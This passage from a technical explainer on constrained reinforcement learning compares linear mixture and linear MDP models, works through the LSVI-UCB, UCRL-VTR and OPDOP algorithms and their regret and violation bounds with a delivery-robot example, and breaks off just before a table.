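The mixture bound is smaller only in the second row. In the tabular case, the bound with the larger exponent of d is ten times smaller. These upper bounds omit constants and logarithms, so they do not show which algorithm would do better in practice, but they do show that the exponent of d matters far less than which model fits the available knowledge. *Linear Mixture Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) makes a similar point about planning for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics. In one worked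 instance, its linear mixture sets are smaller than the alternative built on linear MDPs, but it calls a direct comparison unfair because the two approaches need different prior information.

### What the designer must know in advance

For a linear mixture CMDP, the designer must supply d candidate models of where each state and action might lead. This suits systems with known mechanics and a few unknown constants that enter linearly, such as the queueing network. The models can describe movement relative to the current state, such as one step north or one unit less charge, without increasing d. The algorithms also need the averages $\phi_V(s,a)$, so it must be possible to sum or sample over next states.

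For a linear CMDP, the designer must know exactly which state-action pairs are alike, but doesn't need to know anything about where actions lead. Two pairs with the same features have the same distribution over next states, the same reward and the same utility. The model fits relative movement badly, because one step north leads to a different place from every starting point, and each destination is a separate outcome distribution. It works best when actions choose between a few pools of outcomes, as with the depots.

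The designer's knowledge also limits which dangers the agent can learn about. In a mixture, if none of the candidate models includes a hazard, no weighted combination of them will include it either. In a linear CMDP, the agent can discover hazards that nobody foresaw, but only if φ separates the dangerous state-action pairs from the harmless ones.

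## How are the dynamics learned, and what does each model cost?

The designer supplies the features, and the agent uses data to learn the weights $\theta_h$ in the mixture model or the measures $\mu_h$ in the linear model. The learning step is easiest to follow when there is no constraint and the agent knows the reward it is maximising.

Neither model requires an estimate of the transition probabilities themselves. They enter the Bellman equation only through the average value of the next state,

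$$[P_hV](s,a)=\sum_{s'}P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s'),$$

and every observed next state s' gives the agent a noisy sample V(s') of this average. The two models differ in what the agent can do with such samples when V changes, and V changes in almost every episode.

### Value-targeted regression in the mixture model

In a linear mixture MDP the average is $[P_hV](s,a)=\langle\phi_V(s,a),\theta_h\rangle$, which is linear in the unknown weights. The method that Ayoub and colleagues call value-targeted regression uses this directly. Before episode j, the agent computes an optimistic value function $V_{j,h+1}$. During the episode it takes action $a_h^j$ in state $s_h^j$ and sees the next state $s_{h+1}^j$. It then records the pair

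$$x_j=\phi_{V_{j,h+1}}(s_h^j,a_h^j),\qquad y_j=V_{j,h+1}(s_{h+1}^j),$$

and ridge regression of the responses $y_j$ on the vectors $x_j$ gives an estimate $\hat\theta_h$.

The delivery robot works in the first town on a share 0.75 of mornings and in the second town on the rest, but it doesn't know these shares. At the second delivery, a full battery is worth 1 and a low one 0.2. After a fast start, the battery's expected value is 0.6 under the first town's model and 1 under the second's, so $\phi_V=(0.6, 1)$. After a slow start, $\phi_V=(1, 0.6)$. Over many mornings, the robot finds that the battery's value averages 0.7 after a fast start and 0.9 after a slow one. Solving 0.6θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.7 and θ₁ + 0.6θ₂ = 0.9 gives θ = (0.75, 0.25).

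If a low battery were later worth 0 instead of 0.2, the feature vectors would change to (0.5, 1) and (1, 0.5), but θ would stay the same. Records from before and after the change can therefore go into the same regression.

The more common way to learn a model is to fit it to the next states themselves. Ayoub and colleagues argue that value targets focus the fit on the parts of the dynamics that matter for the task. They also worry that the targets come from an imperfect value function and don't identify which state the agent reached, but their regret bound shows that the agent cannot get stuck for this reason.

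Their experimental results are more mixed. In RiverSwim, a chain of three to five states where the agent must swim against a current to reach the large reward, value targets combined with optimism had the lowest regret. The competing algorithms had barely learned a good policy after 100,000 episodes. But when the agent explored by taking occasional random actions instead of using optimism, value targets did worse than ordinary frequency estimates. These environments are tiny, so the results support the principle but provide little evidence about large problems. Ayoub and colleagues point to MuZero, a program that plays Go, chess and Atari games, as a large system that also trains its model on values, though without optimism.

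Their algorithm, UCRL-VTR, keeps all the models whose value predictions fit the data well enough, and plans with the one that promises the highest value from the initial state. Jia and colleagues published a preliminary version for linear mixtures only. Finding the most promising model is intractable in general. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári, in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Mixture Markov Decision Processes*, instead choose the most favourable θ in the confidence ellipsoid separately for each state and action. The maximum then has a closed form, which is the estimate plus the usual bonus:

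$$Q_{k,h}(s,a)=\min\Big\{H,\; r_h(s,a)+\langle\phi_V(s,a),\hat\theta_h\rangle+C\,\|\phi_V(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\Big\},\qquad V=V_{k,h+1}.$$

Here $\Lambda_h$ is the regression's data matrix, $\rho I+\sum_j x_jx_j^\top$. Values range up to H, so C is about H√d. The bonuses at each of the H steps add up to about C√(dK), so the total regret is of order dH²√K.

If the dynamics are the same at every step, each episode gives H observations of a single θ, and Ayoub and colleagues' bound is smaller by a factor of √H, at d√(H³K). Their abstract writes T instead of K, but the smaller bound, with K, follows from their theorem.

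### Least-squares value iteration in the linear model

In a linear MDP the average is linear in the known features, $[P_hV](s,a)=\langle\phi(s,a),w_V\rangle$ with $w_V=\sum_{s'}\mu_h(s')V(s')$. The standard algorithm is LSVI-UCB, short for least-squares value iteration with upper confidence bounds, by Jin and colleagues. It never estimates the measures $\mu_h$ themselves. At the start of episode k the agent works backwards from step H to step 1, and at each step h it does the following:

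1. It forms the matrix $\Lambda_h=\rho I+\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\phi_\tau^\top$ from the features $\phi_\tau$ of the state-action pairs that it visited at step h in earlier episodes.
2. It gives each of those visits a target, $y_\tau=r_\tau+\max_a Q_{h+1}(s'_\tau,a)$. This is the reward plus the latest estimate of what the next state is worth.
3. It computes the regression weights $w_h=\Lambda_h^{-1}\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau y_\tau$.
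4. It sets $Q_h(s,a)=\min\{\langle\phi(s,a),w_h\rangle+C\|\phi(s,a)\|_{\Lambda_h^{-1}},\,H\}$.

The agent then plays the episode, always taking the action with the highest $Q_h$.

In the example of the robot choosing between depots, with the reward left out, suppose the next address is worth 5.4 on average if the robot chooses a depot with 70% pharmacy orders and 30% bakery orders, and 4.4 if it chooses one with 20% pharmacy orders and 80% bakery orders. Solving for the weights gives $w_V=(6, 4)$, so a pharmacy customer's address is worth 6 on average and a bakery customer's is worth 4.

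These two numbers depend on V. If the robot learns that addresses in the north are better than it thought, both may change, but the regression on the old targets would still return 6 and 4. So in step 2 of every episode, the robot looks up the new values of its past addresses and runs the regression again.

### Why recomputed targets cost a factor of √d

The confidence ellipsoid requires noise with mean zero given everything the agent knew beforehand. In LSVI-UCB, the noise in a target is $V(s'_\tau)-[P_hV](s_\tau,a_\tau)$, but the agent computed $V$ after seeing $s'_\tau$, which can badly bias the sample average of $V$. For example, if a robot visits ten different addresses drawn at random from 1,000, then picks the function $V$ that is 1 at those ten addresses and 0 elsewhere, $V$ averages 1 over the sample but 0.01 over all 1,000 addresses.

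LSVI-UCB does not pick V so freely. But the next states in the targets at step h are the same states from which the agent chose its actions at step h + 1, and those visits helped to determine $Q_{h+1}$. Jin and colleagues therefore prove a bound that holds for all the value functions the algorithm could ever produce. If there were only N of them, it would be enough to allow each one a failure probability of δ/N, which replaces log(1/δ) in the bound by log(N/δ). There are infinitely many, so the proof uses a finite set of functions that comes within ε of every one. The size of this set is the covering number $N_\varepsilon$, and with high probability

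$$\Big\|\sum_{\tau<k}\phi_\tau\big(V(s'_\tau)-[P_hV](s_\tau,a_\tau)\big)\Big\|^2_{\Lambda_h^{-1}}\le 4H^2\Big[\tfrac d2\log\tfrac{k+\rho}{\rho}+\log\tfrac{N_\varepsilon}{\delta}\Big]+\frac{8k^2\varepsilon^2}{\rho}$$

for every such V. The last term is the cost of the approximation, and a small enough ε keeps it in check.

How large is the covering number? A ball of radius R in n dimensions needs at most $(1+2R/\varepsilon)^n$ points, so the logarithm grows in proportion to the number of free parameters. The function V depends on the d weights in $w$ and on the d² entries of the matrix $C^2\Lambda^{-1}$ in the bonus. The logarithm is therefore of order d², up to logarithmic factors, and it swamps the first term in the bracket, which is of order d. Taking the square root, C rises from about H√d to about Hd. Over H steps the bonuses then add up to HC√(dK), which gives the regret bound of Jin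 and colleagues,

$$\text{Regret}(K)=\tilde O\big(\sqrt{d^3H^4K}\big),$$

where $\tilde O$ leaves out constants and logarithms.

The d² comes entirely from the bonus. Without it, V would depend only on $w$, whose d parameters add no more to the bracket than the first term does. The extra √d therefore arises because the agent combines optimism with targets that it recomputes from old data.

The mixture model needs no covering number because the agent never recomputes its old regression targets. The agent chose $V_{j,h+1}$ before it saw the next state, so the noise in $y_j$ has mean zero. A new value function $V$ affects only the agent's predictions, through the feature vector $\phi_V(s,a)$. If $\theta_h$ lies in the confidence ellipsoid, the usual bonus bounds the prediction error for every feature vector at once. An agent in a linear MDP could also keep its old targets, but each target would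 then estimate a different vector $w_V$, and a regression on all of them would not estimate any of these vectors correctly.

### The computing cost

The mixture model, however, requires more computation. The agent has to compute $\phi_V(s,a)$ by summing $\phi(s'\mid s,a)V(s')$ over all next states for each of the d features. With 1,000 states, 10 actions and two simulators, a full table of $\phi_V$ takes up to 1,000 × 10 × 1,000 × 2 = 20 million multiplications for each step of the episode. If the states are continuous, the agent must integrate, or sample next states from each model and average. He, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Linear Markov Decision Processes*, note that this can be computationally demanding or even intractable.

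Sparse features do not always help. In the queueing network with 20 queues, each feature involves at most two next states, so each sum is short. But the agent also needs V at those next states, which requires V at the states after them, and so on. If jobs leave the network after processing and no queue is close to empty or full, the network can reach 41 states after one step, 841 after two and 11,521 after three.

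The computation is manageable when the features have a product form, $\phi_i(s'\mid s,a)=\nu_i(s')\,u_i(s,a)$. The sum $\sum_{s'}\nu_i(s')V(s')$ is then the same for every state and action, so the agent computes it once per feature. Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári show that the total running time is A·T times a polynomial in d if a subroutine can evaluate this sum from V's values at a number of states that is polynomial in d.

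LSVI-UCB needs V only at next states the agent has visited, at most K per step. Its running time is of order d²AKT, regardless of the number of states. With d = 10, 5 actions, 50 steps and 1,000 episodes, that is about 25 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can handle. However, the time grows with the square of K, because the agent recomputes all its targets in every episode. Both algorithms take a maximum over actions, so the number of actions must be finite and not too large.

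### Weighting observations by their variance

The mixture model's bound of dH²√K is still larger than necessary, because its derivation allows for noise of size H in every observation. The noise can be that large at one step, but not at every step. Under a fixed policy, the noise terms in an episode are uncorrelated and sum to the difference between the total reward and its expectation. The total reward lies between 0 and H, so its variance is at most H²/4, and the average variance per step is at most H/4. With H = 100, the typical noise has a standard deviation of at most about 5, while the noise at a single step can have one as large as 50.

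To exploit this, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári replace ordinary ridge regression by a weighted version,

$$\hat\theta_h=\arg\min_\theta\;\rho\|\theta\|_2^2+\sum_{j<k}\frac{\big(\langle x_j,\theta\rangle-y_j\big)^2}{\bar\sigma_j^2},$$

where $\bar\sigma_j^2$ is an upper estimate of the variance of $y_j$. An observation with a standard deviation of 1 then counts 25 times as much as one with a standard deviation of 5.

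The agent does not know these variances either, but the mixture model makes them easy to estimate. The variance of V at the next state is

$$[P_hV^2](s,a)-\big([P_hV](s,a)\big)^2=\langle\phi_{V^2}(s,a),\theta_h\rangle-\langle\phi_V(s,a),\theta_h\rangle^2.$$

A second regression, with V² as its target, estimates the first term. The agent adds a margin for the error in this estimate and keeps $\bar\sigma_j^2$ at or above H²/d.

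This minimum comes from the confidence bound. For noise with standard deviation σ and maximum size R, Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári prove a bound with C of order σ√d + R, instead of the older R√d. Dividing by $\bar\sigma_j$ makes the standard deviation at most 1 and, because $\bar\sigma_j$ is at least H/√d, the maximum size at most √d. Both terms are then of order √d. With a lower minimum, the second could dominate.

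The resulting regret bound is

$$\tilde O\Big(d\sqrt{H^3K}+H^2\sqrt{dK}+d^2H^3+d^3H^2\Big).$$

When d ≥ H and K is large, the first term dominates and the gain over UCRL-VTR is a factor of √H. With d = H = 10, the paper's condition on K requires at least 200,000 episodes. When d is smaller than H, which is typical for a mixture of a few simulators, the second term dominates. This term comes from the minimum of H²/d. With two simulators and 50 steps, it is five times the first term, so their sum is six times d√(H³K).

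*Near-optimal* here means close to a lower bound that Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári also prove. In their hard example, the agent moves along a chain of states, and at each step it has a chance of about 1/H of jumping to a state that gives a reward of 1 at each step for the rest of the episode. An action is a list of d − 1 signs. Each sign that matches a hidden pattern slightly raises the chance of a jump, and each mismatch slightly lowers it. The pattern is different at every step, so the agent has to learn (d − 1)H signs from rare jumps. If K is at least about d²H/2, every algorithm has an expected regret of order at least d√(H³K) for some choice of patterns.

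### Is the extra √d inherent in the linear model?

Jin et al. left this question open. Their best lower bound for linear MDPs was smaller by a factor of √d. They warned that hard examples from simpler problems might not carry over, because the requirement that probabilities sum to one restricts the features. He et al. nevertheless use the mixture lower bound for linear MDPs.

The chain fits the linear model. Each state on the chain has the features (1, a, 0), where a is the list of signs, and the rewarding state has the features (0, …, 0, 1). The probability of a jump and the reward are linear in these d + 1 features, and rescaling satisfies the norm limits. So the regret in a linear MDP cannot grow more slowly than d√(H³K) either.

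He and colleagues match this rate with an algorithm called LSVI-UCB++. It uses weighted regression as well, but for a linear MDP that is not enough, because the covering argument would still add its √d. Their way round it is to split the agent's value function into two parts,

$$V_{k,h+1}=V^*_{h+1}+\big(V_{k,h+1}-V^*_{h+1}\big),$$

where V\* is the value function of the optimal policy. V\* does not depend on the data, so the noise in the first part has mean zero and needs no covering number. The second part does need one. But its variance shrinks as the agent's estimate approaches V\*, and eventually the contribution is negligible even with the extra factor.

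The agent does not know V\*, so it cannot measure this gap directly. Instead, it computes a pessimistic value function that lies below V\* and uses the difference between the optimistic and pessimistic value functions as an upper bound on the gap. The weight that an observation receives in episode k must remain valid in all later episodes, so the gap must never grow. To ensure this, the agent takes the minimum of each new optimistic estimate and the previous one.

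A minimum over many functions has many parameters, so updating the value functions in every episode would increase the logarithm of the covering number by a factor of K. He et al. avoid this by updating them only when the determinant of some data matrix has doubled, which happens about dH times, up to a logarithmic factor. Rare updates also make the running time linear in K, at about d⁴H³AK, but this improves on LSVI-UCB only when K exceeds roughly d²H².

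Hu and colleagues (2022) first claimed this rate in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, but their construction of a shrinking gap contained an error. They acknowledge the error in a later version and fix it with the rare updates of He and colleagues. A separate algorithm by Agarwal, Jin and Zhang reaches the same rate with a different argument. The extra √d comes from the analysis of LSVI-UCB, not from the linear model.

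This may not matter for any realistic run. The full bound for LSVI-UCB++ is $\tilde O(d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8)$, and with d = H = 10 the second term is 10¹⁵. Regret is at most H per episode, so a bound is informative only once it falls below HK. The table gives the number of episodes this takes, ignoring constants and logarithms.

| Algorithm | Source | Model | Regret bound | Episodes until the bound is below HK, for d = H = 10 |
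|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCRL-VTR | Ayoub and colleagues | Mixture | $dH^2\sqrt K$ | 10,000 |
| UCRL-VTR+ | Zhou, Gu and Szepesvári | Mixture | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+H^2\sqrt{dK}+d^2H^3+d^3H^2$ | 31,000 |
| LSVI-UCB | Jin and colleagues | Linear | $\sqrt{d^3H^4K}$ | 100,000 |
| LSVI-UCB++ | He and colleagues | Linear | $d\sqrt{H^3K}+d^7H^8$ | 10¹⁴ |

LSVI-UCB++ has a smaller bound than LSVI-UCB only when K exceeds about 10²³, so for any feasible number of episodes in a linear MDP, LSVI-UCB has the better guarantee despite its extra √d. The figures are worst-case guarantees, and the algorithms may do much better in practice. Also, the same d does not describe the same environment in the two models.

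Variance weighting has since become a standard tool. *Near-Optimal Dynamic Regret for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs* (2024) uses it when rewards change between episodes, with the same minimum of H²/d. *Minimax Optimal Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Multinomial Logistic MDPs* (2026) proves variance-dependent bounds for a different model, in which the transition probabilities are normalised exponentials of linear scores.

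The step that removes the √d is harder to reuse under a constraint because it depends on V\*, a fixed function that the agent's estimates approach from above and below. A constrained agent must also estimate the utility of its own policies, which change from episode to episode, so these estimates have no fixed function to approach.

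## How does primal-dual policy optimisation work in a linear mixture CMDP?

A learning agent under a constraint has to estimate both the reward and the utility of its policy, and decide how much weight to give each. The dual variable Y sets these weights. Estimation is the easier part in a linear mixture CMDP, because value-targeted regression works for the value function of any policy, as long as the agent fixes that function before it sees the next state.

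Ding and colleagues combine the two in an algorithm called OPDOP (Optimistic Primal-Dual Proximal Policy OPtimization). They present it as the first provably efficient online policy optimisation method for CMDPs with function approximation. In policy optimisation, the agent keeps a policy and improves it in small steps, whereas the algorithms of the previous section derive a new greedy policy from the latest Q-function.

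### One episode of OPDOP

The agent starts with a policy that picks all A actions with equal probability, with Y = 0 and with both estimated Q-functions at zero. In episode k it does the following:

1. It mixes its last policy with the uniform one, $\tilde\pi^{k-1}_h=(1-\theta)\,\pi^{k-1}_h+\theta\cdot\text{uniform}$, where θ is small.
2. It reweights the actions in every state, $\pi^k_h(a\mid s)\propto\tilde\pi^{k-1}_h(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\big(\alpha\,(Q^{k-1}_{r,h}+Y^{k-1}Q^{k-1}_{g,h})(s,a)\big)$, where α is the step size.
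3. It plays the episode with $\pi^k$. It observes the reward and utility only for the state-action pairs it visits.
4. It updates the dual variable to $Y^{k-1}+\eta\,(b-V^{k-1}_{g,1}(s_1))$, where η is another step size. If the result lies outside the interval from 0 to 2H/γ, it takes the nearest endpoint.
5. It estimates the Q-functions of $\pi^k$ for the reward and the utility.

Step 4 is a projected subgradient step. The slope of the Lagrangian in Y is the utility minus b, and the agent moves Y in the opposite direction, so Y rises when the last policy's estimated utility is below b and falls when it is above b. Suppose H = 10, γ = 0.5, b = 6 and the estimated utility is 5. With η = 0.1, Y rises by 0.1 × (6 − 5) = 0.1. The cap is 2 × 10/0.5 = 40, so Y would need 400 such episodes to reach it from zero.

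In step 5, the agent works backwards from the last step of the episode. For the utility, it computes

$$Q^k_{g,h}(s,a)=\min\Big\{H-h+1,\;\langle\psi(s,a),\hat\theta_{g,h}\rangle+\langle\phi_V(s,a),\hat\theta_h\rangle+\text{bonuses}\Big\},\qquad V=V^k_{g,h+1},$$

and sets the result to zero if it is negative. One bonus covers the unknown utility function and the other covers the unknown dynamics. The value $V^k_{g,h}(s)$ is then the average of $Q^k_{g,h}(s,a)$ over the actions of $\pi^k$, whereas an agent without a constraint takes the maximum. The reward gets the same treatment with its own regression, so the agent keeps two separate estimates of the same $\theta_h$.

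### Why a small step is enough

Earlier primal-dual methods solve the Lagrangian problem outright in each round by looking for the policy that maximises r + Yg for the current Y. Ding and colleagues object that this requires running a complete reinforcement learning algorithm, such as Q-learning, as an oracle inside every round, which takes too much computation for online use. This objection is weaker in a linear mixture CMDP, where a single backward pass with maxima instead of averages would give an optimistic best response with about as much computation as step 5.

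A better reason to update the policy in small steps is that the best response can change abruptly when Y changes slightly. For the delivery robot of the first section, it switches from always starting fast to always starting slow as Y passes 0.4. A policy that moves in small steps passes through the mixtures of the two, one of which is optimal.

The formula in step 2 comes from the performance difference lemma. For any two policies π and π′,

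$$V^{\pi'}_{1}(s_1)-V^{\pi}_{1}(s_1)=\mathbb E_{\pi'}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^H\big\langle Q^{\pi}_h(s_h,\cdot),\;\pi'_h(\cdot\mid s_h)-\pi_h(\cdot\mid s_h)\big\rangle\Big].$$

The gain from switching to π′ is therefore the sum of its advantages under the old Q-function, over the states that π′ visits. If π′ is close to π, the agent can improve the policy at each state separately and ignore the change in which states it visits. To stay close, it maximises the weighted Q-function minus a penalty, $\frac1\alpha D(\pi_h\mid\tilde\pi^{k-1}_h)$, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. The exponential formula gives the exact maximiser, so the agent doesn't have to search for it. This kind of step is called mirror descent.

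Suppose the robot's second delivery is always fast and its updates use the exact values, which are 1.6 in reward and 1.5 in utility for a fast start, and 1.4 in reward and 2 in utility for a slow one. Each update then multiplies the odds of a fast start by exp(α(0.2 − 0.5Y)). The table shows one update from even odds, with a large step of α = 1 to make the effect visible.

| Y | 0.2 − 0.5Y | Probability of a fast start after the update |
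|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.4 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| 4 | −1.8 | 0.14 |
| 20 (the cap) | −9.8 | 0.00006 |

The theorem uses far smaller steps, η = 1/√K and $\alpha=\sqrt{\log A}/(H^2\sqrt K)$. (The theorem's statement has K instead of √K in α, but the proof uses √K, and using K would make the regret bound grow in proportion to K.) In a run of 10,000 episodes, an update at Y = 0 moves the robot from 0.5 to 0.5001.

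Small steps do not make the policy settle, however. With a threshold of 1.8, the best probability of a fast start is 0.4. Y rises while the robot starts fast more often than that, and fast starts become rarer while Y is above 0.4, so both keep oscillating. In a run of a million episodes without the mixing in step 1, the probability of a fast start first rises from 0.50 to about 0.53, then falls to about 0.27. After that it swings between about 0.31 and 0.49, and each full swing lasts about 56,000 episodes. The shortfalls and surpluses cancel over a full swing, so the cumulative violation hardly grows, but the hard violation grows with every swing.

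### What the mixing does

Mixing with the uniform policy gives every action a probability of at least θ/A before the reweighting. This keeps the divergence in the penalty bounded and lets the policy adapt quickly when Y changes. For example, suppose α = 1 and Y stays at 4 for 100 episodes, then drops to 0. Without mixing, the odds of a fast start fall to about 10⁻⁷⁸ and take 900 episodes to recover. With mixing at θ = 1/10,000, they recover in at most 50 episodes.

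This mixing seems unnecessary in OPDOP. The exponential formula never gives an action probability zero, and setting θ = 0 only removes error terms from the proof. Mixing matters more in PD-POWERS, Yu and colleagues' algorithm for changing rewards. The dual variable there has no cap, and the bounded divergence helps control its growth.

Neither mixing nor reweighting takes much computation, but memory is a different matter. Ding and colleagues count storage of order (d² + A)H, on the grounds that the agent can regenerate its policy recursively. This looks too optimistic for a large state space. Leaving the mixing aside, the policy in episode k is

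$$\pi^k_h(a\mid s)\propto\exp\Big(\alpha\sum_{j<k}\big(Q^j_{r,h}+Y^jQ^j_{g,h}\big)(s,a)\Big),$$

so in a state it has never met, the agent needs all of its earlier Q-functions. The guarantee itself does not suffer from such a complicated policy, because the regression in the mixture model needs no covering number.

### How the proof separates regret from violation

Write $V^k_r$ and $V^k_g$ for the agent's estimates of the reward and utility of $\pi^k$ from the initial state, and χ for the cap 2H/γ. The weighted Q-function is never larger than H(1 + χ). The standard analysis of mirror descent, together with the performance difference lemma, then gives

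$$\sum_{k=1}^K\Big[V^{\pi^*}_r-V^k_r+Y^k\big(V^{\pi^*}_g-V^k_g\big)\Big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{2H\log A}{\alpha}+\frac{\alpha KH^3(1+\chi)^2}{2}.$$

The first term on the right accounts for starting from the uniform policy and for part of the effect of the mixing. The second accounts for taking steps of finite size. The next subsection explains why this inequality also relies on optimism.

Since π\* satisfies the constraint, its utility is at least b, so the inequality remains true with b in place of $V^{\pi^*}_g$. The remaining difficulty is that $Y^k$ changes from episode to episode. The dual update is itself a simple online learning method, and for every fixed Y between 0 and χ it guarantees

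$$\sum_{k=1}^K(Y-Y^k)(b-V^k_g)\le\frac{Y^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta H^2K}{2}.$$

Adding the two inequalities replaces all the $Y^k$ by the single number Y. The agent's estimates can then make way for the true values. The cost is the sum of the bonuses at the state-action pairs the agent visited, which the elliptical potential lemma limits to about dH²√K for the reward and Y times as much for the utility. The result is a bound on

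$$\text{Regret}(K)+Y\sum_{k=1}^K\big(b-V^{\pi^k}_{g,1}(s_1)\big)\qquad\text{for every }Y\in[0,\chi].$$

Setting Y = 0 gives the regret bound. For the violation, Y = χ is the natural choice, but the regret could be very negative, because an unsafe policy can earn more than π\*, and a large violation could hide behind it. Strong duality rules this out. The average of the K occupancy measures belongs to some policy π′, whose reward and utility are the averages over the run. Let v be its shortfall in utility. Since $D(Y^*)$ equals the best reward of any safe policy, and is a maximum over all policies,

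$$V^{\pi^*}_{r,1}(s_1)=D(Y^*)\ge V^{\pi'}_{r,1}(s_1)-Y^*v.$$

So π′ can earn at most Y\*v more than the best safe policy. The robot that always starts fast reaches this limit, since it falls short by 0.3 and earns 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 more than the best safe policy. If the combined bound divided by K is δ, then (χ − Y\*)v ≤ δ. The cap χ = 2H/γ is at least 2Y\*, so χ − Y\* is at least χ/2 and v is at most 2δ/χ.

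The argument works with any optimistic way of estimating the Q-functions. Ding and colleagues use this for finite CMDPs with S states and A actions, where the mixture dimension is S²A. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting visits, which replaces the factor S²A in their bounds with S√A. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, the factor falls from 10 million to about 3,200.

### Why the utility estimate is optimistic

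Adding a bonus to the utility makes untested behaviour look safer than it may be, but in this algorithm a pessimistic estimate can make the policy less safe. Suppose the robot has often started fast and hardly ever slow. Under a pessimistic estimate, a slow start always leaves the battery low, which gives a utility of 1, compared with about 1.5 for the familiar fast start. Both are below the threshold of 1.8, so Y rises, which shifts the policy towards the action with the higher estimated utility, the fast start. The robot becomes less safe and gathers even less data about slow starts. With an optimistic estimate, a slow start looks safe, so the robot tries it and learns that it is safe.

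At the mirror descent step, the proof has to handle the estimation error at the states that π\* visits. The agent may rarely visit those states, and the elliptical potential lemma bounds the bonuses only at states the agent does visit. Optimism removes the problem because the error can then only make the left-hand side of the inequality smaller, so the proof can drop it. With pessimistic estimates, the error would have the opposite sign and nothing in the argument would bound it.

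The drawback is that Y reacts late. If the true utility is 5 and the bonuses add 1.5, the agent estimates 6.5, and with b = 6 and η = 0.1 it lowers Y by 0.05 even though its policy is unsafe. In the first episodes, the bonuses are so large that the estimate equals its maximum of H, and Y stays at zero whatever the agent does. This phase can be long. With d = H = 10, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on the average bonus per episode is dH²/√K, or 1,000/√K. This bound falls to 4, the gap between the maximum of 10 and the threshold of 6, only after 62,500 episodes.

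### Two versions of the bound

Ding and colleagues stated a bound of $\tilde O(dH^{2.5}\sqrt T)$ for both the regret and the cumulative violation in October 2020 and kept it in the version published at the AISTATS conference in 2021. Yu and colleagues list $\tilde O(\sqrt{d^2H^4K})$ for the same algorithm in a 2026 comparison table. Because $T = HK$, the published bound equals $\tilde O(dH^3\sqrt K)$, which is larger than the one in the table by a factor of $H$.

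The difference comes from how each paper combines two terms. The supplement to the published version contains an estimation term of dH²√K, which is the figure in the table, and a policy optimisation term of H³√(K log A), which does not depend on d. The theorem covers both with a single expression that uses the larger power of each quantity. Yu and colleagues state that their table assumes d is at least of order H^3.5 log A/γ², and the estimation term then dominates. For H = 10, 5 actions and γ = 0.5, this d is about 20,000. For the estimation term to dominate in OPDOP's regret bound alone, d would only have to be of order H√(log A)/γ², or about 50.

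Neither form shows the role of γ. Ding and colleagues call the constants in their theorem absolute, but the mirror descent inequality contains (1 + χ)², which is about 4H²/γ². The regret bound is therefore of order

$$dH^2\sqrt K+\frac{H^3\sqrt{K\log A}}{\gamma^2}.$$

With d = H = 10, 5 actions and γ = 0.5, the policy optimisation term is about 13,000√K and the estimation term is about 1,000√K. The bound falls below HK after about two million episodes, compared with 10,000 for UCRL-VTR, which has no constraint. So in this example, the constraint adds much more to the worst-case bound than the unknown dynamics do.

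The factor 1/γ² in the regret bound becomes 1/γ if the agent also multiplies α by γ, which it already needs for the cap. For γ = 0.1, this makes the policy optimisation term about five times smaller. The theorem's violation bound can also be tightened. Dividing by χ in the last step of the proof removes a factor of about H/γ from the policy optimisation term and leaves dH²√K + H²√(K log A)/γ, so the table's figure for the violation holds even for quite small d.

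### What the guarantee leaves open

The bound limits only the cumulative violation, so the policy in any single episode may be unsafe. The robot's first policy chooses fast or slow with equal probability, which gives an expected utility of 1.75, below the threshold of 1.8. The last policy may also be unsafe, since it may come from the unsafe half of a swing. After a long run, the agent can instead draw one of its K past policies at random at the start of each new episode. This reproduces the reward and utility of π′, which are close to those of the best safe policy when K is large, although the utility may still be slightly below the threshold.

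The agent must also know γ, or a lower bound on it, to set the cap. If its guess is too low, the cap is higher than necessary and the regret bound grows like 1/γ². Guessing too high is worse, because the cap may fall below Y\*. With a cap of 0.3, the robot's odds of a fast start would rise in every episode (ignoring the mixing), because 0.2 − 0.5 × 0.3 is still positive, and the policy would approach the unsafe choice and stay there. This is unlikely for the robot, whose correct cap is 20 and whose Y\* is only 0.4, but an agent that does not know the environment cannot tell how far its cap is from Y\*.

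## How does optimistic value iteration handle a constraint in a linear CMDP?

OPDOP's policy depends on all of its earlier Q-functions. The confidence bounds in a linear CMDP depend on a covering number, which would be very large for a policy built from thousands of Q-functions. *Provably Efficient Model-Free Constrained RL with Linear Function Approximation* (Ghosh, Zhou and Shroff, 2022) instead builds on LSVI-UCB, which computes each episode's policy from only the latest estimates.

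### LSVI-UCB with two value functions

The agent keeps separate estimates for the reward and the utility. In episode k it works backwards from the last step, and at each step h it does the following:

1. It runs two ridge regressions on the same features. The targets are $r_\tau+V_{r,h+1}(s'_\tau)$ in one and $g_\tau+V_{g,h+1}(s'_\tau)$ in the other.
2. It adds the same bonus to both predictions and caps the results at H, which gives $Q_{r,h}$ and $Q_{g,h}$.
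3. It sets the policy to $\pi_h(a\mid s)\propto\exp\big(\alpha\,(Q_{r,h}+Y^kQ_{g,h})(s,a)\big)$.
4. It averages each Q-function over this policy to get $V_{r,h}$ and $V_{g,h}$.

The agent then plays the episode and updates the dual variable as in OPDOP, with step size η and the same cap, χ = 2H/γ.

The softmax in step 3 looks like OPDOP's policy update, but OPDOP multiplies its last policy by a factor close to 1, while this agent computes its policy from scratch in every episode. Its α is so large that nearly all the probability goes to the action with the highest $Q_r+YQ_g$. At α = ∞ it would always take that action, just as LSVI-UCB always takes the action with the highest Q-value when there is no constraint.

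The method is model-free, so the agent never estimates the transition probabilities. Its running time is of the same order as LSVI-UCB's.

### Why the greedy choice fails

For a fixed Y the best policy is greedy, but there is a reason to soften it, which is that reward and utility have separate value functions. Suppose a state has two actions and Y = 1. Going has a reward value of about 1 and a utility value of 0, while waiting has a reward value of 0 and a utility value of 1. The table shows the effect of changing the estimate of $Q_r$ for going by 0.001.

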